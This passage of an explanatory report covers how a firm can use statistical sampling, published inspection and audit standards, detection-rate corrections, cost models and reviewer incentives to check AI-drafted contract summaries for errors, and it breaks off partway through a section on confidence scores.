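| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

If the invented firm finds two wrong summaries in a sample of 60, its best estimate is that about 67 of the 2,000 are wrong, but the true number could be as high as 204.

The invented firm's true error rate is 3%. A random sample of 60 will contain no wrong summaries about 16% of the time, one about 30% of the time, two about 27%, and three or more about 27%. A manager who sees no errors in September and three in October therefore has little reason to think the error rate has changed.

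Batch size has little effect on the sample needed, unless the batch is small. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, describes the effect as negligible for large populations. A clean sample of 60 gives a limit just under 5% whether the firm produced 2,000 summaries or 200,000. If the firm had produced only 100 summaries and found no errors in 60, it could say that at most three of the 100 were wrong.

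### Misreading the 95%

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper limit over many samples. It is not the probability that the firm's error rate is below 4.9%, because that probability also depends on what the firm knew before it drew the sample. If 3% of its summaries have contained errors for months and nothing has changed, a clean sample of 60 is probably due to chance.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including prior knowledge in the calculation. Suppose the firm thinks its earlier experience is worth about 100 summaries with three errors. Adding 60 error-free summaries makes three errors in 160, so its estimate falls from 3% to 1.9%. The weight of 100 is a judgment, and someone who wants a low estimate can choose a weight that produces one, so the firm should set the weight before seeing the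 sample.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that using upper limits to be cautious may backfire when people put them into further calculations. Suppose the firm is choosing between two AI systems and found errors in none of 60 summaries from the first and six of 300 (2%) from the second. The upper limits are 4.9% and 4.0%, so a manager who compares only those limits will choose the second system. The first system has the higher limit only because the firm tested fewer of its summaries.

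### Plans that allow an error

A firm that releases a batch only if all 59 sampled summaries are correct is using an acceptance plan. A bad batch may pass by chance, which is the consumer's risk that Dodge and Romig wanted to limit. The producer's risk is that a good batch fails by chance, and the firm then reads 2,000 summaries unnecessarily or delays them while it looks for a fault that doesn't exist.

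A larger sample with one error allowed can give the client the same protection while failing fewer good batches. Both of the plans below support a 5% limit at 95% confidence:

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 59 outputs, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 93 outputs, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

If the true error rate is 1%, the batch fails about 45% of the time under the first plan and about 24% under the second. The second plan takes 34 more checks, or nearly seven hours at 12 minutes each, but an unnecessary full review takes 400 hours. The second plan is much better unless the firm is confident that errors are extremely rare.

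Neither plan suits the invented firm, because about four in five of its batches would fail even though its true rate of 3% is below the 5% limit. The firm needs a much larger sample to show that its rate is below 5%. The first two columns below come from the AICPA's table of sample sizes, which Derks (2024) uses to test auditing software in *Benchmark against Appendix A (AICPA 2017)*. The last two columns follow from the same arithmetic.

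| Expected error rate | Sample size for a 5% limit | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 2% | 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 3% | 361 | 11 | 60% |
| 4% | 1,348 | 54 | 54% |

The last column may surprise people who take these sample sizes from a table, because each size is the smallest that supports the limit if the sample contains about as many errors as expected. Real samples often contain more, so even with 361 checks the invented firm would fail 40% of its batches.

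A very low error limit can also cause good systems to fail. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the clean-sample formula to calculate that a firm must check 352 AI drafts and find no errors to show an error rate below about 0.85%. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% is well within that limit but would still fail the test about half the time.

A firm also has to set its sampling plan before it looks at the results. Suppose its first 59 summaries contain an error, so it draws another 59. A batch that is 5% wrong then has two chances to pass, and the consumer's risk nearly doubles, to 9.5%. Extending the first sample to 93 and allowing its one error raises the risk less, to 7.5%. Double sampling plans make a second draw legitimate by setting the rules for both draws in advance.

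### What the published standards add

Firms can look up acceptance plans in ISO 2859-1, a decades-old standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used mostly by manufacturers. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers records and administrative procedures, so it could reasonably apply to contract summaries.

The ISO standard's most useful addition is a set of rules for switching between levels of inspection over a continuing series of batches. A firm starts with normal inspection. If quality gets worse, it moves to tightened inspection, where batches pass less easily. If quality still doesn't improve, the firm has to stop relying on samples until it has fixed the process. If quality stays good, it may take smaller samples. The 2026 edition also lets firms skip inspecting some batches. The final draft, ISO's *Sampling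 procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), allows this when the previous ten batches met certain criteria. The firm then inspects two batches in five, chosen at random.

ISO's draft defines the acceptance quality limit, or AQL, as the worst tolerable quality level, but notes that a batch this bad may still pass with fairly high probability. The switching rules protect the client, because they soon tighten inspection if a process keeps producing such batches. If a supplier says it samples "to an AQL of 1%", the client can't conclude that no more than 1% of the summaries in this month's batch are wrong. For a stand-alone batch, such as the contracts in a single takeover, the second part of ISO's series, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), has plans based on a quality level that should rarely pass.

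ISO 2859-1 also lets a firm set separate limits for different classes of error. The hypothetical firm might accept very few wrong termination dates but a higher rate of less serious mistakes.

Auditors work under ISA 530, or AU-C 530 in the United States. They often use attribute sampling, where each item either passes or fails, to test whether staff followed a procedure. ISA 530 doesn't prescribe a sample size, so an auditor may set it with a formula or by professional judgment. It also permits haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without a system. The formulas above don't work for haphazard samples, because someone who picks summaries off a list may well avoid the long ones without meaning to. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017) counts a sample as representative if it is free from selection bias, even though its error rate won't exactly match the batch's.

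Several of ISA 530's rules would help a firm that samples AI output. The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an error and obtain evidence that the list from which the sample is drawn is complete. If the documents for a sampled item are missing and no other check is possible, the auditor counts the item as an error. The invented firm should do the same when a reviewer can't find the contract behind a summary, since replacing that summary with an easier one would make the results look better than they are.

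An auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the items. Under the same rule, a wrong AI summary of an unusually messy contract stays in the error count unless the firm can show that no other contracts were messy in the same way. Reviewers will often be tempted to exclude such errors.

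### Correcting for missed errors

These calculations all assume that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. To correct for missed errors, a firm needs an estimate of the detection rate.

If reviewers find 70% of wrong summaries, a true error rate of 3% looks like 2.1%. A sample of 60 that the reviewer reports as clean therefore occurs about 28% of the time, compared with 16% if she never missed anything. To correct the upper limit, the firm divides it by the detection rate:

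Corrected upper limit = 4.9% ÷ 0.7 = about 7%

The required samples grow in much the same proportion. The firm needs 85 summaries reported as clean for a 5% limit, up from 59, and 427 for a 1% limit, up from 299.

The detection rate is also an estimate. If it comes from a test with 50 planted errors, it has a margin of error of 12 points either way, so the corrected limit for a sample of 60 is between 5.9% and 8.4%. A cautious firm would use the higher figure.

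Using an average detection rate can also make the sample seem more informative than it is. If reviewers find 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, as in the example with two readers, and report no errors in a sample of 60 summaries, the upper limit is about 5.4% for summaries with an easy error and about 16% for those with a hard one. The firm has learned little about hard errors such as omissions, which may be the ones it most needed to know about.

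Reviewers also flag correct work by mistake. If they find a share d of the wrong summaries and wrongly flag a share f of the correct ones, the firm can estimate the true rate from the reported rate r:

Estimated error rate = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

If d is 70%, f is 1% and the true rate is 3%, the reviewers will report about 3.1%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed errors and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out. False alarms are fairly easy to correct, since a second reviewer can recheck the few summaries that were flagged. Missed errors are harder to find because they are scattered among all the summaries the first reviewer approved.

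It is therefore better to improve the check than to rely heavily on the correction. A firm that reads only 60 summaries has time for a slower check, in which the reviewer works from the contract, lists the important terms herself, and spends an hour on each summary. If this raises the detection rate to 95%, the corrected limit for a clean sample of 60 falls from 7% to 5.1%. The slower check takes 60 hours instead of 12, but it is probably worth the time for a firm that wants to know its true error rate.

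### Errors that come in clusters

AI errors often have a common cause. Prove AI, a software company, gives the example of a system that reads invoices and gets the tax field wrong on one supplier's layout. The system will probably make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are more scattered.

The usual sampling arithmetic works for a simple random sample from a finished batch even if the errors are related, because the firm draws the sample at random. If 60 of 2,000 summaries are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include none of the wrong ones about 16% of the time, whether they are scattered across the month or all come from the same client. Prove AI concludes that the arithmetic is sound only if each item's chance of being wrong is roughly independent of the others', which is incorrect for this kind of sample.

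In Prove AI's example, a firm samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three wrong, all from one supplier's layout. The best estimate is still that about 600 of the 40,000 are wrong, and the upper limit is still 3.9%. But Prove AI is right that the average could hide a supplier whose invoices are nearly all wrong. The firm should look at that supplier's invoices rather than assume that every invoice has a 1.5% chance of being wrong.

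Clustering does undermine the arithmetic when the firm samples whole groups. Suppose the 2,000 summaries are in 100 client folders of 20, and the 60 wrong ones fill three of the folders. For convenience, the reviewer picks three folders at random and reads all 60 summaries in them. Because she has effectively sampled only three folders, she will find none of the wrong summaries about 91% of the time.

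Most cases are less extreme. If m is the number of summaries in a folder and ρ measures how similar they are in being right or wrong, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical, then n summaries drawn this way are worth roughly this many drawn individually:

Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a similarity of only 0.1, the 60 summaries in three folders give about as much information as 21 chosen at random, and the upper limit on the error rate for a sample with no errors rises from 4.9% to about 13%. Reviewers can usually avoid this problem easily by numbering all the summaries and having a computer choose 60 at random, though they may then have to open more folders.

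### Sampling each type of document

If 40 of the 60 wrong summaries are of one type of lease, a random sample of 60 summaries will include none of those 40 about 29% of the time. If the reviewer notices only 70% of the wrong summaries she reads, the firm will learn of none of the 40 about 43% of the time.

Suppose also that the firm handles 200 of these leases a month. One in five of their summaries is then wrong, compared with about 1% of the other 1,800. A random sample of 60 summaries includes six from these leases on average, and perhaps one of the six is wrong. The reviewer may correct it without realising that the whole group has a problem.

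The firm could instead use stratified sampling, drawing 30 summaries from the 200 leases and 30 from everything else. The lease sample would contain six wrong summaries on average, and the chance that it would contain none is less than one in a thousand. Even if reviewers detect 70% of wrong summaries, the chance that they would find none in the sample is only about 1%.

The firm must then project the result for each group to that group alone and add the projections together, as ISA 530 requires of auditors. If it finds six errors among the 30 leases and none among the 30 other summaries, it should estimate that 40 leases and no other summaries are wrong, or 2% of the batch. It can't apply the overall sample rate of 10% to the whole batch, because it deliberately read a disproportionate number of leases. The estimate for the other 1,800 summaries is weak, since a clean sample of 30 only gives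 an upper limit of about 9.5% on their error rate.

Stratified sampling requires more checks because each type of document needs its own sample. If the firm handles ten types and wants a 5% limit for each, it needs at least 590 checks. If it only wants to know whether any type has gone badly wrong, it could use a 20% limit. Derks's table gives a sample of 14 for that limit, so 140 checks would be enough to examine all ten types. That seems a sensible use of a small budget, because an error rate of 20% usually has a cause that the firm can find and fix.

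Stratified sampling works only if the firm has guessed which groups might differ. A fault may affect scanned documents, or contracts with more than one amendment, and the firm may never have recorded which documents those are. When sampled errors share a feature, ISA 530 suggests that the auditor identify every item with that feature and check those too. So if one lease in a random sample is wrong, the firm should find out what caused the error and, if the cause could affect similar leases, check the other 199.

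Prove AI argues that a bigger random sample finds a cluster "only a little more reliably". This understates the benefit for a cluster as large as this one, since doubling the sample to 120 cuts the chance of missing all 40 wrong leases from 29% to 8%. The claim is closer to the truth for small clusters, since with ten wrong leases the chance of missing them all falls only from 74% to 54%. Either way, the random sample finds just a few of the wrong leases, and someone still has to search for the rest.

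### When the model, prompt or documents change

As Deming's airline example showed, past results are a safe guide to future work only if nothing relevant has changed. ISO makes a similar assumption. Its plans are for batches from one producer using one process, so a firm with several processes has to sample each separately.

A new version of the model is arguably a new process, even if the vendor calls it an improvement. It may stop making errors on leases but start misreading loan agreements. The same goes for a change to the prompt (the instructions the firm gives the model). If a lawyer adds "keep each summary to one page", the system may leave out terms it used to include. If either change comes halfway through a month, the firm should treat the summaries from before and after it as separate batches.

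A change in the document mix can raise the error rate even if the system stays the same. If the number of problem leases doubles from 200 to 400 and the total stays at 2,000, the number of wrong summaries rises from 60 to about 98, or from 3% to 4.9%. A firm that has sampled each type separately can predict this by applying each type's error rate to the new number of documents. But if it starts to summarise a new type of contract, it has no earlier rate to apply and needs a new sample.

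A small sample is a poor way to tell whether a new model is better or worse. The firm would need to check about 750 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%. It might need fewer if it combined human checks with an AI's labels. It could also run the same contracts through both models and have a reviewer check only the dates, sums and clauses on which the summaries differ. This is much quicker, but it won't reveal errors that both models make.

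Vendors may also change a model without telling their customers. The firm can guard against this by checking 15 summaries a week instead of 60 at the end of the month. If an unannounced update makes 20% of the summaries wrong, a week's sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5% would probably go unnoticed for months.

### Documents, claims or citations

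A firm can count errors per document, per claim or per citation, and the choice can greatly change the error rate. Suppose each summary makes 20 claims, and each of the 60 wrong summaries contains one wrong claim. The error rate is then 3% per summary but 0.15% per claim, so a vendor could truthfully describe the system as either 97% or 99.85% accurate.

The difference matters just as much when reading a sample result. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the upper limit on the share of claims with errors is 4.9%. At 20 claims per summary, the sample amounts to only three summaries' worth of text, and if errors are scattered at random, as many as 63% of the summaries could still contain a mistake.

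Reviewers can't convert the rate of individual errors into the rate of faulty documents, or the reverse, without knowing how the errors cluster. In a set of legal briefs with 20 citations each, where 1% of the citations are wrong, about 18% of the briefs will contain a wrong citation if the errors are scattered. If the errors all occur in a few briefs, the figure could be as low as 1%. ISO 2859-1 allows firms to count either faulty items or individual faults, but uses a different probability formula for each.

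The best unit to check is usually whatever someone will rely on. A client who acts on a contract summary needs all of it to be right, so the firm should report the share of faulty summaries. Counting individual claims is more useful for finding out what goes wrong, such as whether the system gets dates wrong more often than payment terms. Counting citations works for a narrow check, such as whether each cited case exists, but a low rate of invented cases doesn't show whether the real ones support the argument.

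Sampling claims also can't find omissions. If a summary leaves out the liability cap, there is no claim about the cap to sample. To find omissions, the firm has to start from the contracts. For example, it could list eight terms that every summary should cover and sample from the resulting 16,000 combinations of contract and term. The reviewer would look up each sampled term in the contract and check whether the summary covers it accurately.

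Auditors sometimes sample an even smaller unit, a single pound or dollar. They pick pounds at random from the total value of the accounts and examine the item that contains each one, so larger items are more likely to be selected. The invented firm could do the same with contract values, which would make a £10 million contract 100 times as likely to be selected on any given draw as a £100,000 one. It would then estimate the share of contract value with a wrong summary instead of the share of summaries that are wrong. That may be closer to what its clients care about, although a low-priced contract can still carry unlimited liability.

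## What does review cost, and when does it pay?

Full review is worthwhile if the errors it catches would have cost the firm more than the reviewers' time. At the invented firm, the two are nearly equal. Reviewers spend 400 hours a month finding 42 wrong summaries, which saves 420 hours of later work, but the 400 hours don't include the time needed to correct those summaries.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

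Deming had a low opinion of acceptance sampling, the method Dodge and Romig had developed. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), according to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), he called it a waste of money and blamed it for guaranteeing that "some customers will get defective products". He proposed that a firm inspect everything if

Error rate > cost of one check ÷ cost of one escaped error

and inspect nothing if the error rate is lower.

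Every check costs the same and prevents the same expected loss, which is the error rate times the cost of an escaped error, so either every item is worth checking or none is. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes this all-or-none rule as giving the minimum total cost of incoming inspection under certain conditions.

Those conditions are fairly strict. The firm has to know its error rate, and the rate has to be stable. A check has to find every error, and all undetected errors have to cost about the same.

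Sampling a batch helps only if the error rate is unknown or may have changed. If the firm already knows that each summary has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, it learns nothing about the other 1,940 by finding three errors in a sample of 60. Both conditions are common with AI drafts, so Deming's objection is weaker here than in a well-run factory. A firm that decides to check nothing also needs a regular sample to know whether that is still the right decision.

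### Allowing for missed errors

If reviewers miss some errors, each check prevents less, so the break-even error rate is higher:

Break-even error rate = cost of one check ÷ (detection rate × cost of one escaped error)

For the invented firm this is 12 ÷ (0.7 × 600), or 2.9%. It would be 2% if reviewers never missed anything. The true rate of 3% is just above break-even, so full review is the cheapest choice, though not by much:

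| Summaries checked | Hours of review | Escaped errors | Hours lost to escaped errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| 60 at random | 12 | 58.7 | 587 | 599 |
| 1,000 at random | 200 | 39 | 390 | 590 |
| All 2,000 | 400 | 18 | 180 | 580 |

The 20 hours gained by full review disappear if correcting each of the 42 summaries takes more than 29 minutes. Some evidence on repair time comes from software. Lijo reanalysed data on experienced programmers from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. The programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their work after a colleague's review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, although the difference was not statistically significant.

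The error rate matters more. At 2%, full review would take the firm 120 hours more than it saved, and at 5% it would save 300 hours more than it took. A sample of 60 can't distinguish these two rates. But a firm near the break-even rate of 2.9% loses little by choosing wrongly, so it only needs a sample large enough to show whether its rate is far above or far below that.

The cost of an escaped error is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a partner only has to judge whether it is above or below the break-even point. A 12-minute check prevents 0.021 escaped errors on average, so it is worth doing if an escaped error costs more than 571 minutes, or about nine and a half hours.

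Lijo uses the same idea to test claims that AI saves time, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. In one experiment, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some prompting guidance took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which seems unlikely for consulting advice.

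The average time lost per error can also mislead. If 59 errors take two hours each to deal with and one takes 482, the average is still ten hours, but a firm that could recognise the dangerous summary beforehand would spend more time reviewing it. A firm that counts only its own hours leaves out the client's losses, so it will tend to review too little.

### How long should a check take?

Deming's rule treats a check as a fixed task, but a reviewer can spend two minutes on a summary or forty. In Lijo's model, she chooses how long to look. If a draft contains an error, her chance of finding it within V minutes is

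Detection rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from research on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. It implies diminishing returns, since each further minute finds the same fraction of a shrinking number of remaining errors. In the invented example, 12 minutes finds 70% of errors, so κ is about 10 minutes.

The reviewer then picks the time that minimises the total of checking, repairs and escaped errors. If q is the error rate, c the cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one that she finds, the solution is

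Best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

If the error rate is below the threshold q†, she should not check at all.

Leaving out repairs, the threshold for the invented firm is 10 ÷ 600, or 1.7%, and the check that minimizes total hours takes about 6 minutes instead of 12. It would find only 27 of the 60 errors, but the total would fall from 580 hours to about 530. The check that takes the fewest total hours is therefore not the one that protects clients best, at least when a missed error takes up ten hours.

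The model's most surprising result is what happens as the AI improves:

| Error rate | Wrong summaries | Best checking time | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 17.9 minutes | 33 |
| 5% | 100 | 11.0 minutes | 33 |
| 3% | 60 | 5.9 minutes | 33 |
| 2% | 40 | 1.8 minutes | 33 |
| 1% | 20 | none | 20 |

A better AI makes the work faster, but it doesn't reduce the errors left in the finished work until it is good enough that reviewers stop checking. A reviewer keeps looking until the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute. That point depends on how much harm an error would do and how hard errors are to find, not on how many there were at the start.

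If the error rate falls to 1% and the firm follows the model by stopping its checks, 20 errors would reach clients, compared with 18 now. If the firm kept the 12-minute check, six would. Stopping the checks would save the firm 400 hours of review but leave clients slightly worse off than before the error rate fell.

Checking time also falls with the logarithm of the error rate. While the error rate stays above the threshold, each tenfold drop saves 2.3κ minutes of checking, or 23 minutes in the example. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore saves as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%, if errors are costly enough that the reviewer should still check work that is 99.9% accurate.

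### The cost of trusting too much

Suppose the reviewer believes the error rate is 1.5% when it is 3%. Because 1.5% is below the threshold, she stops checking. The firm saves 196 hours of review, but all 60 errors reach clients and add 267 hours of work later. A manager who looks only at review time will think the change was a success.

Lijo gives an exact formula for the loss when a reviewer misjudges the AI's reliability but still does some checking. If she thinks the AI is m times as reliable as it is, the average loss per draft is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. The loss is 6.7κ minutes if she overestimates its reliability tenfold, but only 1.4κ if she underestimates it tenfold. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore assume that the AI is less reliable than it seems.

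This model comes from one independent author, who prepared it with substantial AI help. Its claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse, or at least never slower or better, holds for any detection curve, but its claim that the rate of escaped errors stays constant depends on the exponential formula. When Lijo tried two other curves, the logarithmic rule failed and that rate drifted.

The constant rate also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, a better AI leads to slightly more escaped errors if the reviewer instead stops at the first error she finds. She lets through 0.60% when the error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%.

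In contract review, reviewers probably find errors more slowly than the exponential formula predicts at some points and faster at others. A reviewer finds almost nothing while she is opening the contract and locating the clauses. After that she finds the easy errors quickly and may never find the hard ones. Before using this model to cut its checks from 12 minutes to 6, the firm should measure how many planted errors reviewers find in 6 minutes.

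The model also assumes κ stays the same as errors become rarer, although people tend to overlook rare errors more often. And it assumes that the reviewer cares about the ten hours of work an escaped error causes, even if someone else has to do it. Lijo has tested two of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers.

### Measured review times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time AI saves once professionals have checked its work. The paper presents OpenAI's test of AI on real tasks, such as legal drafting and financial analysis, from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks used for this estimate, experienced professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do each task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's version.

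GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the professionals, but graders preferred its work to the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task when the draft isn't good enough, the average task takes about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times faster. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, both procedures were slower than working without AI.

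These figures may understate the gain, because they are based on the assumption that an expert starts again whenever a draft is worse than a human's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that lost to a human's, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. Lijo calculates that the gain would be a factor of 3.56 if fixing a failed draft took no time. Newer models produce better drafts, which moves the true figure closer to 3.56. Even with perfect, instant drafts, the gain could not exceed a factor of 3.7, because the review still takes 109 minutes.

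The 109 minutes are also an imperfect measure of review because they come from graders who were comparing pieces of work, and a grader can prefer one report to another without checking every figure in it. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes or the time firms already spend reviewing human work. If a partner would have spent an hour on an associate's draft anyway, using AI adds only the review time beyond that hour.

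### When drafts outnumber reviewers

Even a check that is worth its cost may not happen if nobody qualified has time to do it. Naito writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. The invented firm needs 400 hours of review a month, which would take four reviewers with 100 hours each to spare.

If the firm's output doubles to 4,000 summaries and it hires nobody, it can either halve each check to 6 minutes or keep the 12-minute check and leave half the summaries unread. Under the exponential formula, the 6-minute check finds 45% of the errors and misses 66 of 120, while the second option misses 78. The shorter check therefore lets fewer errors through, but only if 6 minutes is long enough to find any. It also hides the weaker review, because the firm's records will still show that a person approved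 every summary.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Halfway through, the company set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) that each engineer completed with the help of AI. It reached the target in ten months.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a human reviewer left a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

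The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterward. This suggests that each reviewer did a roughly fixed amount of careful reading and handled the extra work with quick approvals. But a reviewer could also have read good code carefully and approved it without comment.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and cover only a short period. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so others may adapt differently. The study measured elapsed time rather than time spent working. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written once the target was set took about 20% longer to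 go from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month.

Other evidence from software is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

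Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if output keeps growing at a steady percentage. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical and applies mainly to institutions that can't control how much they receive. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A law firm can avoid the problem by limiting how many summaries it produces.

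When a reviewer has no spare time, spending 12 minutes on one summary also means leaving another unchecked. MIT Sloan describes a working paper by its researcher Catalini that contrasts the rapidly falling cost of automation with the flat cost of human verification. If that continues, reviewers' time will account for a growing share of the cost of AI-drafted work.

### Paying reviewers to stay attentive

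Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping reviewers attentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might delay better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

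Suppose the invented firm can't tell whether a reviewer has opened the contract, and she would rather not open it. The firm offers her a bonus for every correct summary. A 12-minute check raises the chance that a summary is correct by only 2.1 percentage points, so the bonus must equal at least 571 minutes' pay to make the check worth her effort. Because nearly every summary would be correct, the firm would owe almost 19,000 hours' pay a month in bonuses for 400 hours of checking. If the error rate fell to 1%, the bonus would have to triple.

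No firm would pay this, so in practice the reviewer would stop checking. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Under their assumptions, if payment depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to keep people making a real effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

The proof assumes that pay can't be negative and that reviewers respond only to money and effort. Professionals who sign their work can also face sanctions, lawsuits or the loss of a licence. A large penalty for a rare error can motivate a reviewer without the firm paying a bonus for every correct summary, so the paradox should be weaker for a lawyer than for an hourly worker checking labels online. But a junior employee who checks drafts that someone else signs may have incentives closer to the hourly worker's.

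Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she catches. Her incentive then depends on how many errors the firm plants rather than on the AI's own error rate. If the invented firm plants errors in 100 of its 2,000 summaries, a bonus of 5.7 hours' pay per catch makes a 12-minute check worthwhile for her. She catches 70 of them, so the firm pays for about 400 hours, which is how long the 2,000 checks take. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected, because these look natural.

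A firm can also pay reviewers directly for their effort if it can observe that effort. If reviewers have to record the page where they found each key term, the firm can spot-check the page numbers instead of inferring effort from errors that rarely occur.

### Cheaper checks, risk tiers and limits on volume

Making errors easier to find may help more than making them rarer. If the invented firm could halve κ to 5 minutes, for instance by having the AI cite the clause and page for every statement, the best check in Lijo's model would still take about 6 minutes, but escaped errors would fall from 33 to 17 and the total monthly burden from about 530 hours to 380. The real gain would be smaller, because this estimate assumes that the references speed up the search for every kind of error. They don't help reviewers find omissions, and a misleading reference can make a wrong statement more convincing.

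Risk tiers can save even more. Suppose again that 40 of the 60 wrong summaries come from the 200 problem leases. The lease error rate of 20% is far above the 2.9% break-even rate, while the rate for everything else is 1.1%, well below it. Applying Deming's rule to each group separately gives a better result than any single policy:

| Policy | Hours of review | Escaped errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
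| Review nothing | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Review everything | 400 | 18 | 580 |
| Review only the leases | 40 | 32 | 360 |

The firm would save 220 hours compared with full review, but 14 more wrong summaries would reach clients each month. The firm should probably use some of those hours to check a regular sample of the other 1,800, in case their error rate rises above break-even.

The example also illustrates a recommendation from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative that firms prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an AI's 60 errors are spread evenly over all the documents, the firm spends at least 580 hours with the 12-minute check, compared with 360 hours if most of the errors are in leases.

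People already use informal tiers. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how closely they checked according to the stakes, their interest in the task, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Adjusting to the stakes makes sense, but adjusting to the time available means that work gets the weakest review on the busiest days, however important it is. Confidence may also be based only on a run of plausible drafts. A firm can reduce both problems by deciding in advance which documents always get a full check. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend treating expert attention as scarce and reserving it for decisions that need human judgment.

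A firm can also limit how much the AI produces. Naito proposes that institutions such as patent offices cap the amount of work they admit for review, measured in countable features such as pages and claims, and make any excess wait. Counting pages requires no judgment about quality, so enforcing the cap doesn't use up reviewers' time. In Naito's simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. However, the inputs were assumptions, and Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

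The invented firm could limit itself to releasing 2,000 fully reviewed summaries a month, the most its four reviewers can check in their combined 400 hours at 12 minutes each. It would give up some of what AI offers, and a competitor may not be as careful. But a summary may not be worth producing if it isn't worth 12 minutes of a reviewer's time and the firm wouldn't be comfortable sending it out unread.

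## Can confidence scores or a second AI reduce human checking?

Confidence scores can reduce human checking if an AI system is reliably less confident when it is wrong. In a 2026 test on financial documents, they cut by about half the share of work that a person had to check, although more errors than intended sometimes got through. A second AI model helps less than one might expect because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

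### Selective review

In selective review, each output has a confidence score. Outputs above a chosen threshold go out unread, and a person checks the rest. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use this method to extract facts about battery tests from published sources. They calculate the errors that nobody reviews as a product:

Unread errors as a share of all outputs = share passed × error rate among those passed

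Suppose the invented firm's system scores every summary, and the 1,000 with the highest scores contain only 10 of the 60 wrong ones. If the firm passes those 1,000 unread, 1% of them are wrong, or 0.5% of the month's output. Reviewers check the other 1,000 and find 35 of the 50 wrong ones.

| Summaries checked | Hours of review | Escaped errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
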